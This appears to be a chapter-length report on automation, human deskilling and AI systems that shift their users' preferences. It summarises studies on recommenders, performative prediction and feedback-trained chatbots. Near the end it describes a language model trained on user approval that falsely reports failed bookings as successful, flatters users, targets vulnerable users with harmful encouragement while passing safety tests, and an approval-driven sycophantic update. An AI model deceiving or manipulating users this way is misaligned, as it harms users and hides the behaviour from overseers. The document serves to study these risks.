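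One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. An officer was supposed to check that they were closed, but the official inquiry found that officers had come to check only that somebody was there to close them. They were also under pressure to leave quickly and get to the bridge.

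The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed unless told otherwise. Captains had asked for an indicator light, but managers had refused. The company's ships had sailed with their doors open before without a disaster, which made the practice look safer than it was. A new crew member can learn such shortcuts from colleagues as the normal way to work, whereas a driver with partial automation has to discover them for herself.

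Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold back these pressures for long. He wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible and help people learn to work near it. On the ferry, for example, an indicator light on the bridge would have shown whether the doors were closed. His model is less useful for prediction, because it has no measure of how close an organisation is to the boundary. Before an accident, harmful drift can look just like a genuine improvement in efficiency.

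### Foreseeable misuse and the driver's responsibility

The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers some of this adaptation. It deals with hazards that arise when a car's systems have no fault but cannot cope with a situation, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Manufacturers following ISO 21448 should consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a driver might turn the automation on where it does not work properly, or look at her phone and be unable to take over in time. The standard does not cover deliberate modification of the system.

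Whether misuse is foreseeable depends on what manufacturers know. Since the Tesla study, it is much harder for a carmaker to argue that it could not have predicted drivers learning to nudge the wheel just often enough to satisfy the car's monitoring. The NTSB used a similar idea in 2020, when it asked for monitoring standards that account for foreseeable misuse.

Tesla and Ford put more emphasis on the driver. According to Ott, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. Ford's manual makes drivers responsible for keeping their eyes on the road. Ford also pointed out in its response to the NTSB that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in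 March 2026 that the case was still pending.

This view is partly right. Drivers choose to pick up their phones, and no manufacturer can prevent every misuse. Stricter monitoring also bothers drivers who are doing nothing wrong. About half of the warnings in the Tesla study went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers might also take less care if they thought the manufacturer was responsible for whatever happened.

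An analyst cannot predict how often drivers will look away by deciding who is to blame for a crash. A safety case that relies on drivers watching the road needs evidence that they do, even if the law requires them to. The driver's inattention in Philadelphia also endangered the people in the stopped cars, who had no say in how she used the automation.

Courts can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a 2019 crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for his dropped phone when the car killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

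## Loss of skill under automation

A driver who looks at her phone while the car steers can still drive well if she looks up in time. But after years of letting the car steer, she may also have become a worse driver. An alert can restore her attention but not her skill, so a safety analyst needs to know which she has lost.

People use "deskilling" for three different problems. A pilot can lose some of her skill at flying approaches by hand after years of automatic ones. A programmer who has always had AI help may never learn to find a bug herself. A radiologist may have the skill but not use it, because the software usually marks the tumour before she has searched for it. The remedies also differ, since the pilot needs practice and the programmer needs teaching, while the radiologist needs a reason to search for herself. All three might do equally badly in a single test, which makes the evidence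 hard to interpret.

### How practice and disuse add up

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a simple equation to keep track of skill:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ)·K(t) + effective practice

K(t) is a person's skill at a task in period t, and δ is the fraction of that skill they lose each period. Practice counts as effective only if it improves later performance, so hours on a course or clicks on an "approve" button may not count.

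In an invented example, a pilot has a skill of 10, loses 10% of it each period, and gains 1 from practice, so her skill stays constant. A new autopilot then cuts the gain from practice to 0.2. Her skill falls to 9.2 after one period and 6.7 after five, and settles near 2. An evaluation that ended after one period would miss most of this decline. A newcomer who starts at 0 and gets the same reduced practice only ever reaches about 2. While the experienced pilot is still at work, her remaining skill can hide the fact that newcomers no longer learn to fly by hand on the job.

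The rate of loss differs between skills. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on skill retention after a period without practice. According to Gan and Gan's summary, skills decayed with disuse, and the decay was greater for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones. The analysis covers people who had stopped using a skill altogether. Most people who work with automation still do part of the job, so they may lose less.

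### What pilots lose

In 2014, Casner and colleagues compared how well 16 airline pilots had kept their physical and cognitive skills by having them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who more often let their minds wander while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

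Bainbridge worried that operators would lose fine manual control of a process. These results suggest that operators may lose their mental picture more easily than their manual skill, at least in the case of pilots who learned to fly before they relied on automation.

Hand skills still depend on practice. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flight experience or the time since flight school. This fits the equation, in which practice from long ago has mostly decayed. An airline therefore can't rely on a pilot's total hours to measure her current skill.

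Neither study followed the same pilots before and after they began using automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann also did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

One before-and-after comparison comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen during the examination.

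Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

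The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination. The centres' results, some of them calculated here from the published counts, differ a lot:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
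| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Most of the drop came from the two centres that had started highest. At the other two combined, the rate fell from 22.3% to 19.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors with lower rates had less to lose, but also acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own.

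Not every missed adenoma is dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that a real decline could have gone undetected in the study.

### Skill, habit or workload?

The doctors did not choose the timing or the use of the AI, but many other things changed during those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the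 bowel, which might have shown whether they rushed.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. In 20 randomised trials, AI had raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. But doctors using it in Poland found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. Fewer adenomas among the later patients, or the effect of the heavier workload on every examination, would explain the low rate at least as easily.

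If the doctors did get worse at working without AI, a change of habit seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. Three months is very little time to forget something they had done for decades, as Osmani also notes, and they were still getting practice, since the number of diagnostic examinations without AI fell by only about a fifth. Other researchers, whom Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may continue to search less thoroughly when working without AI.

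A patient examined on one of those days is affected the same way whether the doctor has lost her skill or stopped using it. The difference matters to a hospital trying to fix the problem, because reminding doctors to search might restore a habit within days, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

The study drew several letters. The researchers' reply appears with the letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In it, they call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for properly designed trials to test whether the effect is real.

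### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

A later trial followed doctors through three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

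| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors. The three who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The researchers had expected doctors to learn something lasting from using AI, but found no sign of that either.

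This is not an exact replication, because the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit, but doctors could also have regained a lost skill during the last phase, since every examination gave them practice. An average over the whole phase would hide poor performance in the first few weeks.

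The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little reason to change how they searched. The results for this group are still statistically compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have offset some loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the others did not change significantly. But ordinary learning over three years is hard to separate from the effects of AI. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone did. They do not establish whether doctors who still use AI on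 some days do worse on the days without it.

### Skills people never learn

Experienced doctors learned to find polyps before AI was available, but many programmers now learn with AI help from the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They had 52 mostly junior developers complete coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, using Trio, a Python library new to them. All of the developers then took a quiz without AI.

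Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would most need to check an AI's code. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Developers who had the AI write the code, handed over more of the work as they went along, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged less than 40%. Those who had it generate code and then asked questions until they understood the result, requested explanations along with the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% or more, about as well as the people without AI.

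Only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves. Those who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn, so telling other developers to ask for them might help less. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and Gan and Gan treat the experiment as evidence about how people form skills, not as an estimate of how skills deteriorate over the long term.

Most research on generative AI and thinking measures short-term differences. In one study, by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting from their own essays immediately afterwards. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that such studies don't establish a decline that persists once people stop using the AI, and they treat irreversible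 decline as a hypothesis.

### Safety analysts and the AI's first draft

People can also keep a skill but have few chances to use it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies this to safety engineers who start from an AI-drafted hazard analysis. An engineer assessing a robot for elderly people's homes might get a sound list of mechanical failures and collisions from the AI, and never ask what happens if a resident with dementia misunderstands the robot.

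Siddique describes four ways this could happen. The AI's draft frames how the engineer thinks about hazards. She spends her time checking what the AI found, because looking for what it missed is open-ended. If she finds something new, she may doubt it because the AI did not mention it. Managers who have seen the AI produce a draft in minutes may give her less time.

In this theory the effects multiply. If each of the four effects left an engineer with 80% of her ability to find new hazards, for example, together they would leave her with 41%. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking the draft, but nobody measured this. The proposed remedy is for engineers to do their own analysis before seeing the AI's. That seems sensible, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing an AI's analysis did not clearly do better.

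### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

People can lose practice as a side effect of using automation. An organisation may also deliberately let their skills decline, because maintaining those skills costs money and good automation makes them less useful. Gan and Gan model an organisation that looks for errors using its staff and an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Each period, the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for.

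They treat evidence from the staff and the checker as adding up, in the manner of signal detection theory. With their chosen numbers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of catching an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, K is the staff's skill, C is what the checker contributes, and 0.25 is what people without special training can contribute. When the checker fails, C is zero. The organisation aims for the lowest total cost of errors, practice and training, with these results after a long period without a failure:

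| Checker | Routine practice kept | Skill K | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (C = 6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (C = 16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation cuts back on practice because, under the formula, staff skill adds little to detection while the strong checker is working. Raising skill (K) from 0.48 to 5.12 would then increase detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%, compared with an increase from about 53% to 87% with the weak checker working. Skill still matters during a failure, but only 3% of working periods lead straight into one.

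The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm its errors cause, so the result does not depend on carelessness or on someone else bearing the harm. If it bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep even less skill, and with the medium checker its detection rate at the start of a failure would be 23% instead of 50%.

The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. A manager who looked only at the overall average would overlook this added risk to people who depend on the staff during a failure. Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time would raise its costs by about 15% with the strong checker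 and not at all with the others.

These percentages come from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the failure rate and a skill loss of 15% per period for illustration, and a period has no set length. The main result also requires that a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker is working. Some tools make that skill more valuable, for example by producing information that only an expert can interpret. The model shows that an organisation can make sensible decisions at every step and still end up with staff who cannot take over.

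### A promise to retrain

The organisation in the table recovers fairly quickly because its training takes effect in the next period, but real training can take longer. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that staff need a skill of at least 1 to work safely without the checker, lose 10% per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins.

If their skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with

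1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, operators' starting skill must be the required skill divided by (1 − δ)^(L − 1), where δ is the fraction of skill lost per period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect. If operators lost 15% per period, as in the table, they would need a starting skill of 1.628.

This is arithmetic, so it applies whatever caused the loss, but its assumptions may not hold. Staff might keep up their skill by working by hand during the failure. The organisation might have trainees about to qualify, or be able to bring in experts. If none of these applies, a plan to retrain people after the automation fails won't help with the decisions they have to make before they are retrained.

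### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Some regulators do not leave the amount of practice to the employer. Gan and Gan describe the American rules:

| | Reactor operator | Airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | Three takeoffs and three landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| If a reactor operator falls short or a pilot has not done enough | 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming | May not serve as a pilot on airline flights |

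Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements matter because a quiet shift counts towards the minimum as much as a difficult one. Similarly, three landings give a pilot practice at handling the controls but may give her little at the navigational thinking that Casner's pilots found hard.

Manual flying practice is difficult to track when it is only encouraged. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to include more manual flying in routine operations and training, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots maintained their manual skills and could not readily determine how often they flew by hand.

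Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch without help, and would plant known errors in people's work to test whether they catch that many. Such tests have to be large. In Gan and Gan's example, the margin of error with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too wide to detect one period's loss of skill.

### Which skills can people let go?

Practice takes time from other work, and people don't need to preserve every skill that a machine replaces. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend scheduling practice with the AI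 off and monitoring doctors' performance separately with and without it.

This is a reasonable aim, but the letter contains no evidence that the doctors redirected their attention in this way. The benefit would also depend on what the AI adds. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer cases or deaths.

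Whether an organisation can let its staff lose a skill depends largely on what else it can do when the automation stops. Gan and Gan accept that it may need little or no human reserve if it has another good check, can safely delay the decision, or can get outside help in time. A clinic can often postpone a routine colonoscopy when its AI breaks down, but pilots have to fly the aircraft themselves if the autopilot disconnects over the Atlantic.

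Postponing procedures works only if somebody knows that the AI has failed. If the AI is running but missing polyps, the clinic has no reason to postpone, and the doctor can find them only if she still searches for herself.

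## AI systems that change their users

A doctor may stop searching for polyps herself when an AI marks them on her screen, but nobody trains the AI to make her rely on it. Other systems learn from the people who use them. A video app records what each person watches and adjusts its recommendations to keep her watching, and a chatbot's developer can train it on the answers that users liked. Such a system scores higher if it changes a user's tastes in a way that makes her easier to please.

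User state means a person's preferences, beliefs, habits and skills, treated as variables that a system can change. When the system also learns, its training can favour any change in user state that raises the system's score, including changes that neither the user nor the designers wanted.

### An app with two kinds of video

Suppose an app can show a user varied videos or provocative ones. Varied videos earn 1 point of engagement at every step. The first provocative video earns only 0.8, because she doesn't much like it, but it shifts her taste, and provocative videos then earn 1.2 per step. These are the app's totals if it sticks to one kind:

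| Steps | Varied | Provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 119.6 |

An app that maximises engagement at the next step shows varied videos every time and doesn't change the user's taste. Over two steps, shifting her taste produces the same total engagement as leaving it unchanged. Over three or more steps, shifting her taste produces more engagement, and the difference grows with the number of steps.

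A larger initial loss only delays the point at which shifting her taste benefits the app. If the first provocative video annoyed her enough to lose the app 10 points, shifting her taste would still produce a higher total reward over 57 or more steps. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for users with two possible states and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than before it, influencing the user is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

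The app's training only has to try different sequences of videos and favour those with high totals, so the app doesn't need a concept of taste or a plan to manipulate anyone.

### Which version of the user should judge?

Whether the app has served this user well depends on which of her preferences count. Suppose that before the shift she would rate every provocative video at 0.8, and that after it she would rate the varied ones at only 0.6:

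| Ten videos | By her earlier taste | By her later taste | By her taste at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Provocative | 8 | 12 | 11.6 |

The earlier user would choose the varied videos, and the later user would choose the provocative ones. The app's engagement score is the last column, so by that score the shift is an improvement.

A formula that contains only these numbers cannot distinguish manipulation from teaching. With provocative videos, one reason to side with the earlier user is that the app produced the later user's taste. But suppose the app offers piano lessons instead. The first lesson is a chore, then she acquires a taste for them and enjoys every later lesson more than anything the app showed her before. The numbers are identical, yet most people would now side with the later user. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the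 same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples seem desirable.

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state, θ, which the system's actions can change and which determines how she evaluates what happens. The video app maximises

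Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t)

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, and θ_t is the user's state at that moment. Replacing θ_t with θ_0 would judge every step by the preferences she started with. They compare eight such objectives and find a case where each one goes wrong:

| Objective | Preferences that count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Rewards moving her towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
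| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores all her earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
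| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Allows influence that pays immediately, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick them, and the system may still push her away from them |
| Unambiguous benefit | All of them: no version of her may be worse off than without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

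Real-time reward fails for Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. As with the provocative videos, its total reward is positive from the third step on.

An AI system judged by initial reward, meaning what the user wanted at the start, gains nothing by changing what the user wants. But this standard fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant judged by that ambition would be rewarded for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even after he comes to hate it.

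Carroll and colleagues constructed these cases to show that each objective can fail, so we can't infer from them how often it would. They also assumed that the designer already knows every version of the user's preferences. A real designer would know much less and would also have an employer with revenue targets. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

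### Keeping the system short-sighted

Designers could limit a system to a one-step horizon, which kept the video app from influencing its user, but this doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust the app less later. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait because the lost trust then reduces the system's total reward. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

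A developer can also believe that a system is short-sighted when its training as a whole is not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines this kind of shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a change in who uses a news app or what they click on. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it, however long it trained.

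One test of whether a program acts on hidden incentives has it play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its score now but takes away one point in the next round. A program designed to maximize only its score in the present round should always defect. If it cooperates, it is acting to raise its future score, as a video app does when it shifts a user's taste.

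Ordinary training almost always produced defection. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the programs often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each program still learned only from the present round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better later and so were kept. One simple learning method learned to cooperate in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

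A company could create such an outer loop by accident. Suppose it builds several versions of the video app, each trained only on the next click, and after 30 steps keeps the one with the most engagement. A version that happens to favour provocative videos will have scored 35.6 points per user, against 30 for a version that shows varied ones. The company will keep the version that shifted people's tastes, although none of the versions optimised for later clicks.

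Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program acts to gain a later benefit from one environment, the benefit goes to the program that replaces it there. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

In that simulation, showing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and users used the service more when they found its articles more interesting. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so its presence shows little. The important result is that a different training method increased the shift without any change to the performance measure.

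### Penalising changes of taste

Designers could instead let the system plan ahead but penalise it for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose doing this before a recommender goes live. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted preferences with users' initial ones and with the "natural" ones users would have developed if the app had recommended items at random.

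They tested the idea on simulated users. The figures are average totals per user:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made them most predictable. Judged by users' initial preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. That left the recommender with less engagement than the short-sighted one. A company paid by advertisers would have little reason to accept that loss voluntarily.

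Those figures depend on the designer knowing exactly how users' preferences change. When the designer used a predictive model instead, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's score. It gave an unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. Someone who used the estimate to decide whether a single recommender was safe could therefore get the wrong answer.

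The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting users' preferences, which may not be true of every real app. A random feed is also not the same as having no recommender.

The penalty also discourages changes people want. A tutor that leaves a student's interests and abilities unchanged has failed. A therapist's client may at first defend the habits that make him unhappy, and a chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those habits.

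AI can change people for the better. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes et al., 2025) describes a study in which Indonesian high-school students who practised with a personalised AI reading platform understood texts better than a control group. It also cites evidence of harm, including students who did worse on their own after practising mathematics with ChatGPT. A penalty on all change in users would apply to both results.

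Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first can still change preferences incidentally, for instance by showing someone a good argument, which the second would have reason to withhold. They think the first is often preferable, though their own experiments show how hard it is to guarantee that a system has no incentive to change preferences.

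### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can change people even if it only tries to predict them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a customer may not repay a loan and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. They measure a model's error on the behaviour that results from using it:

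PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, not the user's state. D(θ) is the distribution of cases once people have responded to the model, ℓ is the error on one case, and PR, the performative risk, is the average error.

The coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to a video app. Suppose 70% of one group of users would click on political videos. The app displays a video more prominently if it expects a click, so the true click rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 points its prediction is above 50%. When the app predicts 70%, the rate becomes 72%. The developers retrain it to predict 72%, and the rate rises to 72.2%. After a few more rounds, prediction and behaviour agree at about 72.2%. They call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

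The app can achieve a smaller error than the stable prediction gives if it takes its own influence into account. To minimise squared error, it should predict 75%, which makes the true rate 72.5%. The prediction is deliberately too high, but it makes users slightly more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. The gain is tiny here (an average squared error of 0.2000 against 0.2006) and would grow with the app's influence. In *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call reducing error by predicting behaviour more accurately "learning" and reducing it by changing behaviour "steering". They also discuss "performative power", a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions.

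Retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model cause only small changes in behaviour and the error measure has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously. A stable model fits the people it has helped to shape, but they may be worse off than before.

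People also change on purpose to get a more favourable prediction. For example, a loan applicant may learn what improves the bank model's prediction and change accordingly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This theory treats humans as fixed in one respect. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, no matter when a company deploys it. Under this assumption, if a company replaced a harmful recommender with its predecessor, users would return to their earlier behaviour. The assumption does not fit the user in the video example, whose taste has already shifted.

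### Training on users' approval

The evidence so far has come from equations and simple simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a real language model, though on simulated users. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly had Llama talk to these users, then trained it towards the answers they liked.

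The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme, and encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or steal.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% had descriptions implying they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest sensible advice. A developer who sampled conversations at random could easily miss this. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy) often showed no increase.

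Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from that data helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

In the therapy experiment, the model identified people who already had a weakness. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the model could not benefit later from changing someone. In the experiment most like the video app, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acted on the advice and then rated the chatbot again. The model learned to leave out the risks because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The model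 is also far weaker than those now in use, so the work is best read as an early demonstration of a mechanism.

A milder version happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

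Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting flattery. Short-term approval was enough to produce the flattery, without any long-term planning.

### What flattery does to judgement

Agreeable answers can affect how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people got advice about conflicts with others from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The sycophantic AI made people less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

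One reason may be that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This finding was exploratory, so it is less certain than the main result. The experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, which may differ from what they did later.

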